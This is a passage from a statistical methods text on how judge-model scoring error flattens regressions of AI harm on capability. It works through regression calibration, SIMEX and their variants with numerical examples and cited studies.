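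More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models. The correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies and were right 91–93% of the time. Those three judges together gave about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The error correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only about 0.07, so a mixed panel reveals more of the error.

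If the judges in the running example had an error correlation of 0.56, their disagreements would reflect only 44% of the error variance, or 0.22. The analyst would estimate λ as 0.853 and correct the slope to 0.39. This is closer to the true 0.5 than the 0.339 from repeated runs, but it recovers only about a third of the reduction in slope caused by the noise.

### Agreement with humans

If people accurately grade some of the same responses, the variance of the difference between the judge's score and the human grade is Var(U). It includes run-to-run noise, repeated mistakes and bias towards particular models. Errors in the human grades usually inflate the measured variance.

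Agreement among judges doesn't guarantee agreement with people, so it also helps to compare the judges' scores with human ratings. Anand used judges to compare summarisation systems that three experts had also rated. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability of the scores from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with the experts' ranking (Kendall's τ, where 1 is a perfect match) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

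Published studies rarely report the variance of these differences. Many report Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between raters and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same scores were shuffled at random. For numerical scores, disagreement is the mean squared difference. Unlike the simplest agreement measures, α can handle any number of raters and several types of scale.

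But α does not equal λ, which the correction needs. In the running example, perfect human grades would have a variance of 1 and the judge's scores a variance of 1.5. The mean squared difference would be 0.5 between the human grades and the judge's scores, and 2.5 between random pairs of scores, so α would be 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.80, whereas λ is 0.667. An analyst who divided the naive slope by α instead of λ would get 0.42.

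Percentage agreement is even less suitable. Norman and colleagues calculate that 85% agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, corresponds to a Cohen's κ of about 0.48. In its basic form, κ also treats all disagreements alike, so when a person gives a 5, a judge's score of 4 counts as just as wrong as a 1. The analyst therefore can't convert κ into an error variance and needs the paired scores themselves.

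### Averaging to the level of whole models

In a model-level regression, suppose true quality varies between models with a variance of 0.04, and the judge grades 500 responses from each model with an error variance of 0.5 per response. If the errors on different responses are independent, averaging leaves a variance of 0.5/500, or 0.001, and

λ = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.001) = 0.976.

Averaging over responses removes more error than averaging over runs. The judge repeats its mistake about a given response on every run, but it makes different mistakes on different responses, and over 500 responses these largely cancel. A high ρ between runs therefore matters much less here than in a response-level regression.

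The judge's tilt towards a model doesn't cancel. Suppose this tilt varies between models with a variance of 0.01 and is unrelated to quality and harm. Then

λ = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.001 + 0.01) = 0.784.

With a true slope of 0.5, the naive slope is now 0.392. An analyst who has measured only the noise subtracts 0.001 from the total variance of 0.051, estimates λ as 0.98 and corrects the slope to 0.40. Grading more responses doesn't solve this, because the true λ can't rise above 0.04/0.05, or 0.80.

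Anand estimated this ceiling from about 350,000 judgments. He had nine judges score 42 systems, made from 14 language models with three prompt set-ups each. The ceiling for a single judge is

Var(system) / (Var(system) + Var(system × judge)),

where the second term in the denominator measures how much the judges differ about particular systems once their overall leniency is taken out. On MT-Bench questions, the ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges and 0.80 with the six current ones. Treating the 14 models as the units, as a model-level regression would, lowered the nine-judge figure to 0.40.

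*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that show a similar pattern. Five models answered 80 MT-Bench questions, and the same five models graded all the answers. In a two-way analysis of the published averages, the variance between models is 0.44, and the variance of the judges' disagreements about particular models is 0.33. Sampling noise accounts for less than 0.01 of that 0.33. An analyst who corrected only for sampling noise would estimate λ at about 0.98, but the consistency between judges is 0.57. Much of the disagreement comes from the smallest judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, which gave all five models nearly the same score. Without it, consistency rises to 0.77. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but both consistency figures are well below 0.98.

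These figures are probably too favourable, because a tilt that all the judges share counts as a real difference between models. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about the average score of a panel. Averaging over judges reduces only the part of the tilt that differs between them. If half of the 0.01 in the worked example were common to all judges, a panel of five would raise λ from 0.784 to 0.87, and even a very large panel of such judges could not raise it above 0.89.

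Changing the question can help more than adding judges. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score from 0 to 5, the single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986. That estimate comes from only 11 systems and four judges. Pairwise comparison also requires showing each pair in both orders, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If the judges share a mistaken preference, the win rates will still reflect it.

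To include the shared part of the tilt, the analyst has to compare the judge with people separately for each model. The number of models then limits how precisely the analyst can estimate the variance of the tilt. Even if the analyst knew the judge's tilt towards each of 18 models exactly from human grades, and those 18 tilts had a variance of 0.01, a 95% interval for the underlying variance would run from about 0.006 to 0.022. Over that range, the corrected slope in the worked example runs from 0.45 to 0.73, before allowing for uncertainty in the naive slope.

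## Regression calibration step by step

Statisticians developed regression calibration around 1990, largely for studies of diet and disease, because people's reports of what they eat contain a lot of error. Bernard Rosner, Walter Willett and Donna Spiegelman published a version in 1989 that rescales the naive slope. Raymond Carroll and Leonard Stefanski published one in 1990 that replaces the scores in the regression with predicted values. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* that the two versions are algebraically equivalent for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression.

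The standard reference on these corrections comes from STRATOS, an international group of statisticians that writes guidance for observational research. The first part, *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables* (2020) by Keogh, Shaw and colleagues, presents regression calibration and SIMEX as two of the simpler methods. The second part, by Shaw, Gustafson and colleagues, covers more complex methods, including likelihood and Bayesian approaches. According to STRATOS, only a minority of published papers adjust their estimates for measurement error.

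### The algorithm

The analyst needs a validation sample of responses that the judge has scored and people have graded for their true quality X. She then takes four steps.

1. In the validation sample, regress X on the judged score W and the covariates Z. The result is the calibration equation, X̂ = a₀ + a₁W + a₂Z, which estimates E[X | W, Z], the average true quality of responses with that score and those covariates.
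2. Use the equation to predict X̂ for every response in the main data.
3. Regress harm Y on X̂ and Z. The coefficient on X̂ is the corrected slope.
4. Resample the validation sample and the main data with replacement, repeat steps 1 to 3 on each resample, and take a confidence interval from the spread of the slopes.

The running example has no covariates, so a₁ equals λ, which is 0.667. The predictions have a variance of 0.667, compared with 1.5 for the scores, and a covariance with harm of 0.333. The slope is therefore 0.333/0.667 = 0.5, the true value.

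To see why this works in general, average both sides of the harm regression over responses with the same W and Z:

E[Y | W, Z] = α + β E[X | W, Z] + γZ + E[ε | W, Z].

If the error is nondifferential, W provides no information about harm beyond what X and Z provide. The last term is then zero, and the slope on E[X | W, Z] is β. The predictions still contain error, but *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2023) explains that this is Berkson error, which does not change the slope in a linear model.

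If the error is differential, the last term varies with W, and that variation becomes part of the estimated effect of quality. *Causal Covariate Selection for the Imputation-based Regression Calibration Method* (Tang, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of patients whose illness changes how they report their past diet. More human grades of quality don't solve this, because they make the estimate of E[X | W, Z] more precise but don't change the last term.

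The human grades can be noisy, because they are the outcome in step 1 and random noise in an outcome doesn't bias a slope. Li and colleagues require only that this noise is unrelated to the judge's error. Suppose the human grades in the running example have noise with variance 0.3. Regressing them on the judge's scores still gives a slope of 0.667. But an analyst who used the variance of the difference between judge and human scores as the judge's error variance would get 0.8, estimate λ as 0.467, and overcorrect the slope to 0.71.

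### Using replicates or an assumed error variance

Without human grades, the analyst can still build a calibration equation if she is willing to assume that the error is classical. With no other covariates, the equation is

X̂ = mean of W + λ(W − mean of W).

*Observer ratings of neighborhoods* applies this formula to repeated ratings of residential areas, with the intraclass correlation as λ. The formula pulls every score towards the average. If the average score is 6 and λ is 0.667, a response that scored 9 gets a predicted quality of 8, and one that scored 3 gets a predicted quality of 4.

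Since X̂ is a linear function of W with slope λ, a one-point difference in X̂ corresponds to a difference of 1/λ points in W. Regressing harm on X̂ therefore gives exactly the naive slope divided by λ. In the linear case, the analyst can skip predicting X̂ and just divide the naive slope by λ, which gives 0.333/0.667 = 0.5.

Nab and colleagues describe a way to estimate λ from replicates without computing any variances. The analyst runs the judge twice and regresses the second score on the first. If the errors on the two runs are independent, the slope estimates λ. The estimate depends on the arbitrary choice of which run comes first, so Nab and colleagues also offer a maximum-likelihood method that treats all the runs alike. Neither method corrects for mistakes that the judge repeats on every run.

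If the analyst can only guess at the error variance, she can try several values. The scores in the running example have a variance of 1.5. An assumed error variance of 0.25 gives a λ of 0.833 and a slope of 0.40, while 0.75 gives a λ of 0.5 and a slope of 0.67. Nab and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis when there is no validation information.

When the regression includes covariates, the analyst has to divide the naive slope by the λ that applies after adjusting for them, which is 0.42 in the release-date example. Dividing the naive slope of 0.21 by 0.42 gives 0.5. Using the unadjusted λ of 0.667 would give only 0.31.

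### Standard errors

The analyst has to estimate λ, and the uncertainty in that estimate carries over to the corrected slope. If the estimates of λ and the naive slope come from separate data, the standard error of the corrected slope is approximately

SE(corrected) = √[SE(naive)² + (corrected slope)² × SE(λ)²] / λ.

Suppose the naive slope is 0.333 with a standard error of 0.05, and λ is 0.667 with a standard error of 0.06. In the running example this corresponds to about 220 responses in the main data and 62 human-graded responses. The corrected slope is 0.5, and its standard error is

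√[0.05² + 0.5² × 0.06²] / 0.667 ≈ 0.087.

If the analyst treated λ as known, she would get a standard error of 0.05/0.667, or 0.075. Statistical software prints this smaller figure in step 3 because it treats the predictions as ordinary data. The 95% confidence interval should run from 0.33 to 0.67, but the software would report 0.35 to 0.65.

Grading more responses with the judge shrinks only the first term under the root. With 62 human grades, the standard error can't fall below 0.045 however large the main data set is. The second term grows with the square of the corrected slope, so it is zero when that slope is zero. The naive regression is therefore still enough to test whether capability has any effect on harm.

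The bootstrap in step 4 accounts for both sources of uncertainty, as long as each resample repeats the calibration as well as the harm regression. If the validation sample is part of the main data, Nab and colleagues resample its members separately from the rest, so that every resample has the same number of human grades. When the responses come from many models, the analyst should resample whole models, because responses from the same model resemble each other.

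Boe, Lumley and Shaw (2022), in *Practical considerations for sandwich variance estimation in two-stage regression settings*, warn against the usual shortcut for turning her resamples into an interval. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors can give intervals that contain the true value less often than they should. They provide software for an alternative, the sandwich estimator, which combines the equations of the two regressions to estimate the variances of all the coefficients together. It takes less computing time than the bootstrap. Fieller's method, another alternative, accounts for the lopsided distribution that results from dividing by an uncertain number. In the running example it gives an interval from 0.34 to 0.69.

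If the analyst also has harm measurements for the human-graded responses, she can regress harm directly on the human grades and combine that slope with the calibrated one, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. Nab and colleagues call this efficient regression calibration. With 62 human grades, the direct slope has a standard error of about 0.11, and the calibrated slope has a standard error of 0.087. Combining them lowers the standard error to about 0.07.

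### Small samples and very noisy scores

The correction removes bias but increases variance, and in a small sample the extra variance can outweigh the benefit. Suppose the analyst in the running example has only 18 models and knows λ exactly. The root mean squared error is about 0.25 for the naive slope and about 0.29 for the corrected slope. The corrected slope is more accurate only above roughly 28 models. In a smaller sample, the naive slope's confidence interval is still centred on the wrong value, so a small sample is not a good reason to report the naive slope alone.

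Having to estimate λ makes the corrected slope less accurate, particularly when λ is small. Nab (2023), in *Correction methods for measurement error in epidemiologic research*, simulated samples of various sizes, each with a second data set of the same size for estimating λ. With 50 observations, the corrected slope was less accurate than the naive one when λ was 0.2 or lower. With 25 observations, it was less accurate when λ was 0.3 or lower. Most of the error came from the occasional sample with an estimated λ near zero, because dividing by a number near zero gives a very large slope.

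Nab also gives a real example from a German nutrition study, in which a wearable monitor measured how much energy people used in physical activity. By that measure, an extra 1,000 kilocalories a day went with 3.2 percentage points more lean body mass. A questionnaire on the same people gave a slope of −0.7, which regression calibration changed to −18.7. The questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.10 with the monitor, so the correction divided the slope by about 0.04. Dividing by a small positive number keeps the wrong sign and magnifies the error. The bootstrap interval, from −270 to 217, at least makes it obvious that the estimate is useless.

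### Which covariates to include

Any covariate that affects both quality and harm belongs in both the calibration equation and the harm regression. In the running example, adding release date (Z) makes the calibration equation X̂ = 0.42W + 0.47Z. Regressing harm on X̂ and release date then gives a slope of 0.5 for quality and 0 for release date, which removes the false effect of 0.23 that release date had in the naive regression.

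If the analyst leaves release date out of the calibration equation but keeps it in the harm regression, the slope on quality is 0.31 and the false effect of release date stays at 0.23. This mistake is easy to make when one team validates the judge and another studies harm, because the first team may publish a single calibration slope without knowing which covariates the second will use.

Tang and colleagues simulated the effect of omitting a covariate that affects both quality and the outcome. The slope was 55% too large when they omitted it from both the calibration and outcome regressions, 97% too large when they omitted it from the outcome regression alone, and 7% too small when they omitted it from the calibration regression alone. In the release-date example, where the covariate tracks quality more closely, this last omission made the slope 37% too small.

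A covariate can also matter because it affects the judge's errors. Suppose the judge overrates long answers, and long answers also do more harm than short ones of equal quality. Length then links the judge's error to harm, and the error is nondifferential only after adjusting for length. In the simulations of Tang and colleagues, leaving such a covariate out of both regressions made the slope 32% too large. Including it only in the calibration equation removed the bias, but the estimates had about four times the variance, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true slope as little as 69% of the time. Including it in both regressions avoided these problems.

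Tang and colleagues found that when a covariate predicts quality but has no effect of its own on harm, including it only in the calibration equation gives slightly more precise estimates. That gain is small compared with the bias that results if the covariate does have its own effect on harm, so it is safer to include it in both the calibration equation and the harm regression.

A covariate that lies on the path from capability to harm causes a different problem, which *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* also discusses. Suppose more capable agents make more tool calls, and each call is another opportunity to do harm. The number of calls then helps to predict quality, but using it only in the calibration equation makes the slope too large, because X̂ picks up some of the harm from extra calls that are unrelated to capability. Using it in both the calibration equation and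 the harm regression gives a slope that omits the part of capability's effect that works through tool calls. An analyst who wants the total effect should leave the number of calls out of both.

### Using a calibration equation on new data

Human grades are expensive, so an analyst may want to borrow a calibration equation from another study that used the same judge. Li and colleagues showed that, if the judge makes errors in the same way in both data sets, the corrected slope is right when the variance of true quality, after adjusting for covariates, is also the same in both. The average quality and the shape of the distribution can differ. In one of their simulations, quality was normally distributed in the main data and had a skewed gamma distribution in the validation data, and the correction still had very little bias.

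If the variances differ, the corrected slope with classical error tends to

β × (1/Var(U) + 1/V_val) / (1/Var(U) + 1/V_main),

where V_val and V_main are the variances of true quality in the validation and main data. Suppose people graded only responses from the strongest models, where quality has a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. The calibration slope there is 0.333, and the corrected slope is 0.333/0.333, or 1.0. That is twice the true value and further from it than the naive slope. If the validation sample is more varied than the main data, with a variance of 2, the calibration slope is 0.8 and the corrected slope is 0.42, still an improvement on 0.333.

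Li and colleagues conclude that a borrowed equation usually leaves less bias than no correction, and their formulas give the conditions under which it leaves more. In the running example, it leaves more bias when the variance of quality in the validation sample is less than half that in the main data.

The analyst can check for this without new human grades by comparing the variance of the judge's scores, after adjusting for covariates, in the two data sets. In the example with only the strongest models, the scores have a variance of 0.75 in the validation sample and 1.5 in the main data. If she believes the error is classical, she can take the error variance of 0.5 from the validation sample instead of the calibration slope, and compute λ for the main data as (1.5 − 0.5)/1.5. A new version of the judge or a reworded prompt may change the errors, and then she can't reuse either the error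 variance or the slope.

### Logistic and Cox models

In linear regression, the correction is exact in large samples if its conditions hold. In logistic regression it is only approximate, because noise flattens the slope by more than the factor λ. According to Tang and colleagues, the approximation is good either when β² × Var(X | W, Z) is small, for example below 0.5, or when the outcome occurs in fewer than about 5% of cases and the scatter around the calibration equation is constant.

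For a logistic slope of 0.5 in the running example, the first quantity is 0.25 × 0.333, or about 0.08, which is comfortably small. For a slope of 2 it is 1.33, which is why dividing by λ recovered a slope of only 1.65.

Cox regression relates covariates to the time until an event, such as the number of steps before an agent first takes a harmful action. If more capable agents do harm sooner, they also leave the data sooner. A given judged score then corresponds to a lower true capability among the remaining agents than it did at the start, so a calibration equation fitted to all the agents becomes less accurate over time. The problem is small when capability has little effect on harm, when the scores are accurate, or when few agents do harm.

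### Correcting for errors in AI-extracted medical data

The closest current use of regression calibration to the LLM-judge problem comes from medicine. Companies now sell data sets of variables, such as diagnoses, that an AI system has extracted from patients' records. The seller usually checks a sample against human reviewers but gives customers only accuracy figures. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) shows how a customer could correct a Cox regression if the seller published calibration summary statistics instead.

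The company regresses each true covariate on all the extracted ones and publishes the slopes as a matrix B. The researcher fits an ordinary Cox regression to the extracted data and multiplies the naive coefficients by the inverse of Bᵀ, the transpose of B. With a single covariate and classical error, this is division by λ. The matrix also corrects for errors that are correlated between covariates, which dividing each coefficient by its own λ would not do. The same approach would suit a regression like that of Ivey and colleagues, in which one judge graded seven features of each answer.

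Sondhi tested the method on simulated data with 1,500 patients in the main study, 300 in the validation sample, and four covariates with correlated errors. One coefficient had a true value of 0.50, which the naive regression underestimated by 0.256 on average and the corrected one by 0.015. The naive estimate of another coefficient was already almost right because the flattening and the influence of the other covariates' errors nearly cancelled, and the correction made it very slightly worse. Intervals contained the true coefficients 82–92% of the time when they treated B as known and 94–99% of the time when they allowed for uncertainty in B.

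The results were worse when the relationship between true and extracted values was curved. As the curvature went from mild to severe, the coverage of the better intervals for one continuous covariate fell from 96% to 81%. For yes-or-no covariates, coverage was about 88% even in the mild case, because a straight line describes a probability poorly. A judge that gives nearly every good answer a 9 would cause a similar problem, which would show up in a plot of human grades against judged scores in the validation sample.

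Sondhi also analysed records of 5,000 intensive-care patients after adding artificial errors to three covariates, and the correction brought the estimates closer to those from the clean data. Because every error in these tests was artificial, the tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold or nearly hold, but not whether real extraction errors satisfy those assumptions. The main assumption is again that the errors are nondifferential. An AI system that reads a patient's whole record could violate this assumption if notes about the patient's death influenced how the system recorded earlier diagnoses.

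The method also requires accurate outcomes, and Sondhi calls it an open problem when AI extracts both covariates and outcomes. BAD-ACTS nearly meets this requirement because it checks for harm with rules, but HearsayBench does not. The method also does not cover analyses of a subgroup that the researcher selects using an extracted variable. An analyst who kept only the responses that a judge scored 5 or higher would have this problem, because the judge's errors would put some responses on the wrong side of the cutoff.

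## SIMEX step by step

Leonard Stefanski, who had helped develop regression calibration, published simulation extrapolation with J. R. Cook in 1994. In their method, the analyst adds more noise and measures how much it flattens the slope, so they don't need a formula for the flattening.

### The algorithm

The analyst first needs an estimate of Var(U), the variance of the judge's error. She then takes four steps, using the settings that *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) describes as usual.

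1. Choose several noise levels ζ (zeta), such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
2. At each level, add a random number with mean zero and variance ζ × Var(U) to every judged score, and refit the harm regression. The error in the scores now has variance (1 + ζ) × Var(U).
3. Repeat step 2 about 100 times at each level and average the slopes.
4. Fit a curve through the averages and the naive slope, which belongs at ζ = 0. The height of the curve at ζ = −1, where (1 + ζ) × Var(U) is zero, is the corrected slope.

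In the running example, true quality has variance 1, the judge's error has variance 0.5 and the true slope is 0.5. The average slopes in a large sample are:

| ζ | Error variance | λ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.571 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

The analyst can add noise but not remove it, so she can't simulate ζ = −1. She has to extrapolate to it, and the corrected estimate therefore depends on the curve she fits.

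### Choosing the curve

*Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (Spicker, Wallace and Yi, 2021) lists three common choices: a straight line, a quadratic, and the rational curve a + b/(c + ζ). In the running example, the corrected slope is 0.390 with the straight line, 0.449 with the quadratic, and 0.5, the true value, with the rational curve.

The rational curve is exact here because it has the same form as the attenuation formula. With one noisy covariate in a linear regression, the slope at noise level ζ is

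β × Var(X | Z) / (Var(X | Z) + (1 + ζ) × Var(U)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by Var(U) turns this into b/(c + ζ), where c = 1 + Var(X | Z)/Var(U). In the running example it is 1/(3 + ζ), which equals 0.5 at ζ = −1. The value at ζ = −1 is also the naive slope divided by λ, so an analyst fitting a straight line to harm gets the same answer from regression calibration without simulation.

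Most analysts use the quadratic anyway. Cai, Xie and Ogden (2026), in *Scalar-on-function regression with measurement error in the functional regressors*, explain that fitting the rational curve can be numerically unstable. The curve goes to infinity at ζ = −c, and for a noisy judge that point is close to −1. For example, if λ is 0.2, c is 1.25, and a small error in the fitted c changes the answer a lot.

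The quadratic is stable, but it doesn't bend enough, and the shortfall grows with the noise. For a true slope of 0.5 and the noise levels above, the large-sample results are:

| λ | Naive slope | Quadratic SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.498 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.485 |
| 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.449 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.374 |
| 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.270 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.171 |

With one covariate and these noise levels, the quadratic can't raise the naive slope by more than about 82%, however noisy the judge is. This limit prevents absurd estimates, but it can also make a wrong estimate look reasonable. In the German nutrition study that Nab reanalysed, regression calibration turned a slope of −0.7 into −18.7, whereas quadratic SIMEX would have given about −1.3. Both corrected slopes have the wrong sign, since the slope from the wearable monitor was 3.2.

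Nab and Groenwold mention a quartic curve as a way to reduce the bias. In the running example, it gives 0.488. However, the quartic estimate is a weighted sum of the five average slopes, with weights as large as 45, compared with 3 for the quadratic. These larger weights magnify any randomness left over from the simulation, so the analyst would need many more refits.

### Other coefficients and other models

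Adding noise to the scores changes every coefficient in the regression, and SIMEX extrapolates each one. In the release-date example, where the date has no effect of its own on harm, the naive regression gives 0.21 for quality and 0.23 for release date. The rational curve corrects these to 0.5 and 0. The quadratic gives 0.33 and 0.14, so it leaves more than half of the false release-date effect.

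SIMEX is most useful when nobody has worked out a formula for the attenuation. *Does Timing Matter?* (2026) recommends it for computational models because it works with any model the analyst can refit. In logistic regression, it can also account for flattening that λ leaves out. In the earlier example with a true slope of 2, dividing by λ gave only 1.65. With the same approximation for the naive slope at each noise level, SIMEX gives 1.59 using the quadratic but about 1.97 using the rational curve. The added noise flattens the S-shaped curve in the same way as the judge's errors did, so the trend in the slopes reflects both sources of attenuation.

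### Standard errors and the error variance

Spicker and colleagues derive a sandwich estimator for the variance of the SIMEX estimate, but many analysts use the bootstrap. As with regression calibration, they have to repeat the whole procedure on each resample. With 100 refits at each of four noise levels, 500 resamples require about 200,000 regressions. This is quick for a linear regression but can be very slow for a complicated model.

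A correct standard error doesn't remove the bias from extrapolating with the wrong curve. In the running example, with 50 responses and a known error variance, quadratic SIMEX has a standard error of about 0.14, compared with 0.17 for regression calibration. Its smaller spread outweighs its bias until the sample reaches about 130 responses. With 1,000 responses, its 95% interval would contain the true slope only about two times in three, and with 10,000, almost never.

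SIMEX depends on the estimate of Var(U) as much as regression calibration does, so an analyst who has measured only run-to-run noise will again leave the slope almost uncorrected.

Splitting the grading between judges can also bias the estimate of error variance. Suppose judge A, with an error variance of 0.2, grades 90% of the responses, and judge B, with an error variance of 0.8, grades the rest. Both grade a small shared sample. The usual calculation weights the judges equally and gives an error variance of 0.5, but the average over the main data is 0.26. Dividing the slope by the λ based on 0.5 would overcorrect it to 0.66. Spicker and colleagues recommend estimating a separate variance for each source of scores. If the two judges' errors are independent, the analyst can estimate each judge's error variance by taking the variance of that judge's scores in the shared sample and subtracting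 the covariance between the two judges' scores.

If the amount of noise varies between responses, Spicker and colleagues cite a variant called empirical SIMEX. It builds the extra noise for each response from the differences between that response's replicate scores, so the analyst doesn't have to assume the same error variance for every response.

### Comparison with regression calibration

Nab and Groenwold compared regression calibration and SIMEX in simulated linear and logistic regressions. They varied the reliability of the measurement, the sample size and the strength of the relationship, and created 5,000 data sets for each scenario. They used a quadratic curve for SIMEX and gave both methods unbiased information about the error variance.

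Across the scenarios, the median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19.0% for SIMEX. Regression calibration's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, compared with a median of 85% for SIMEX. SIMEX had a slightly lower median mean squared error (0.005, compared with 0.006). The improvement came in linear regressions with small samples or very noisy measurements.

Most of the bias comes from the quadratic curve. At a reliability of 0.333, the large-sample calculation above implies a shortfall of 46%, and SIMEX fell short by 45–48% in the logistic simulations. Its coverage also got worse with better data. In the linear simulations, coverage dropped to 53% with 10,000 observations and to 15% when the covariates explained three quarters of the variance in the outcome.

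A study of pregnant women shows a similar gap in real data. Using a single blood pressure reading with a reliability of 0.6, Nab and Groenwold found that each extra 10 mmHg was associated with 1.18 μmol/L more creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Regression calibration raised this estimate to 2.04 and SIMEX to 1.67. They then treated the error variance as unknown and tried a range of values. The regression calibration estimates rose steadily with the assumed variance, from 1.75 to 2.38. The SIMEX estimates showed no clear pattern, because randomness in the simulations affected them more than the assumed variance did. More refits would reduce that randomness, but they reasonably prefer regression calibration for sensitivity analysis.

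SIMEX has done better where estimates of reliability are unstable. In genetics, *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses* reports that SIMEX was more dependable than dividing the slope by its estimated reliability, which worked poorly because the estimate was sometimes close to zero even when the true reliability was high.

SIMEX also did better in a large comparison of methods for estimating curves, although the researchers had expected it to come last. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the STRATOS group tested which correction best recovers a relationship whose shape the analyst doesn't know in advance. To keep the comparison fair, one team generated the data and hid the true shapes, while three others wrote code for SIMEX, for Bayesian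 methods, and for regression calibration and multiple imputation. The first team then ran that code on new data.

*Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports that SIMEX ranked first on 1,500 data sets with a yes-or-no outcome and purely classical error. The figures below are mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, for analyses that used penalised splines, a type of smooth curve.

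| True shape | No measurement error | SIMEX | Regression calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-shape | 5.1 | 5.9 | 85.7 |
| Straight line | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Flat, then a linear rise from below the median | 1.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Flat, then an exponential rise from above the median | 2.6 | 5.1 | 26.5 |
| Rise that levels off | 2.1 | 14.1 | 10.3 |
| All shapes | 2.0 | 4.9 | 11.4 |

These SIMEX figures come from a pointwise version, which extrapolates the curve's height separately at each covariate value. Extrapolating the curve's coefficients instead was usually less accurate.

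The near-tie for the straight line doesn't contradict Nab and Groenwold. That line was so shallow (one standard deviation of the covariate changed the log-odds by only about 0.13) that even a 25% error in its slope added little to the squared error. The large differences came from shapes that bend sharply. Sedki and colleagues can't yet explain why SIMEX did better, and they tested only one noisy covariate, with samples of 2,000 or more.

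When regressing harm on capability, regression calibration is therefore the better choice if the relationship is a straight line. If the analyst suspects that harm stays flat up to some level of capability and then climbs steeply, pointwise SIMEX is more likely to recover the curve.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Adding normal noise is unsuitable when the judge only passes or fails each output. For such verdicts, Helmut Küchenhoff and colleagues developed misclassification SIMEX, or MC-SIMEX, which replaces the error variance with a matrix Π containing the probability of each verdict given the true label. The analyst simulates verdicts whose error matrix is Π raised to the power 1 + ζ, as described in *Regression on imperfect class labels derived by unsupervised clustering*. Setting ζ = −1 gives Π⁰, the identity matrix, which means no errors.

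Suppose half of a set of travel plans are truly competent, the judge gets 10% of each group wrong, and the competent plans have a harm rate 0.30 higher than the others. The plans that the judge passes then have a harm rate only 0.24 higher than those it fails. For ζ = 1, the analyst flips a random 10% of the verdicts again. Some flips correct earlier mistakes, so the total error rate becomes 18%, not 20%, and the difference in harm falls to 0.192. At noise level ζ the difference is

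0.30 × 0.8^(1 + ζ).

A quadratic fitted to the usual five points gives 0.297 at ζ = −1, which is almost exactly right. The quadratic works better here than in the running example because this curve bends less.

The analyst can use different error rates for good and bad outputs, but she needs to know both, and a single figure for agreement with humans doesn't supply them. With two categories, the two rates must also add up to less than 1, which is true of any judge that does better than guessing. XL-SafetyBench flipped judge verdicts at random, and could have turned this into a correction of this kind by using separate error rates for each type of verdict and adding an extrapolation step.

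### Scores with a ceiling and a floor

A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't overrate an answer worth 10 or underrate an answer worth 1, so its errors near the ends of the scale don't average zero, as classical errors would. Adding normal noise also produces impossible scores such as 10.8. These are acceptable in a linear regression, because the slope depends only on variances and covariances. Clipping them to 10 would cause a problem, because the added noise would then have less variance than the analyst intended.

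Another option is to treat the scores as categories and use MC-SIMEX. But a five-point scale has a five-by-five error matrix with 20 separate error rates, and estimating them all takes many human grades, especially for rare scores.

Sources disagree about how far SIMEX extends beyond classical error. *Regional Admixture Mapping and Structured Association Testing*, a genetics paper whose noisy covariate is a proportion, calls it extremely useful for errors that aren't classical. Nab and Groenwold write that it is unsuitable for anything but random error. Both are partly right. SIMEX can handle any error that the analyst can simulate in increasing amounts, including errors whose size varies along the scale. But if a judge systematically overrates weak answers, adding random noise to its scores doesn't reveal the overrating. Nghiem and Potgieter (2018) note in *Simulation—Selection—Extrapolation*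 that SIMEX tends to be robust when the errors aren't normally distributed.

### Several noisy scores

If a regression includes several judge-graded features, the analyst has to add noise to all of them at once. Nghiem and Potgieter draw the noise from a multivariate normal distribution with the same covariance matrix as the errors. For seven features, that matrix contains seven variances and 21 covariances. The covariances matter because a judge that overrates an answer on one feature may well overrate it on others.

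Extrapolation also becomes less reliable. Cai and colleagues suggest that correlated covariates or correlated errors may make the simple curves less useful. The quadratic can fail badly, as an invented example with two features shows. Both features have variance 1 and independent errors with variance 0.5, and their true values have a correlation of 0.8. The first feature has an effect of 0.5 on harm, and the second has none.

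| ζ | Coefficient of feature 1 | Coefficient of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.267 | 0.124 |
| 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.119 |
| 1.5 | 0.182 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 0.166 | 0.107 |
| Quadratic at −1 | 0.359 | 0.123 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0 |

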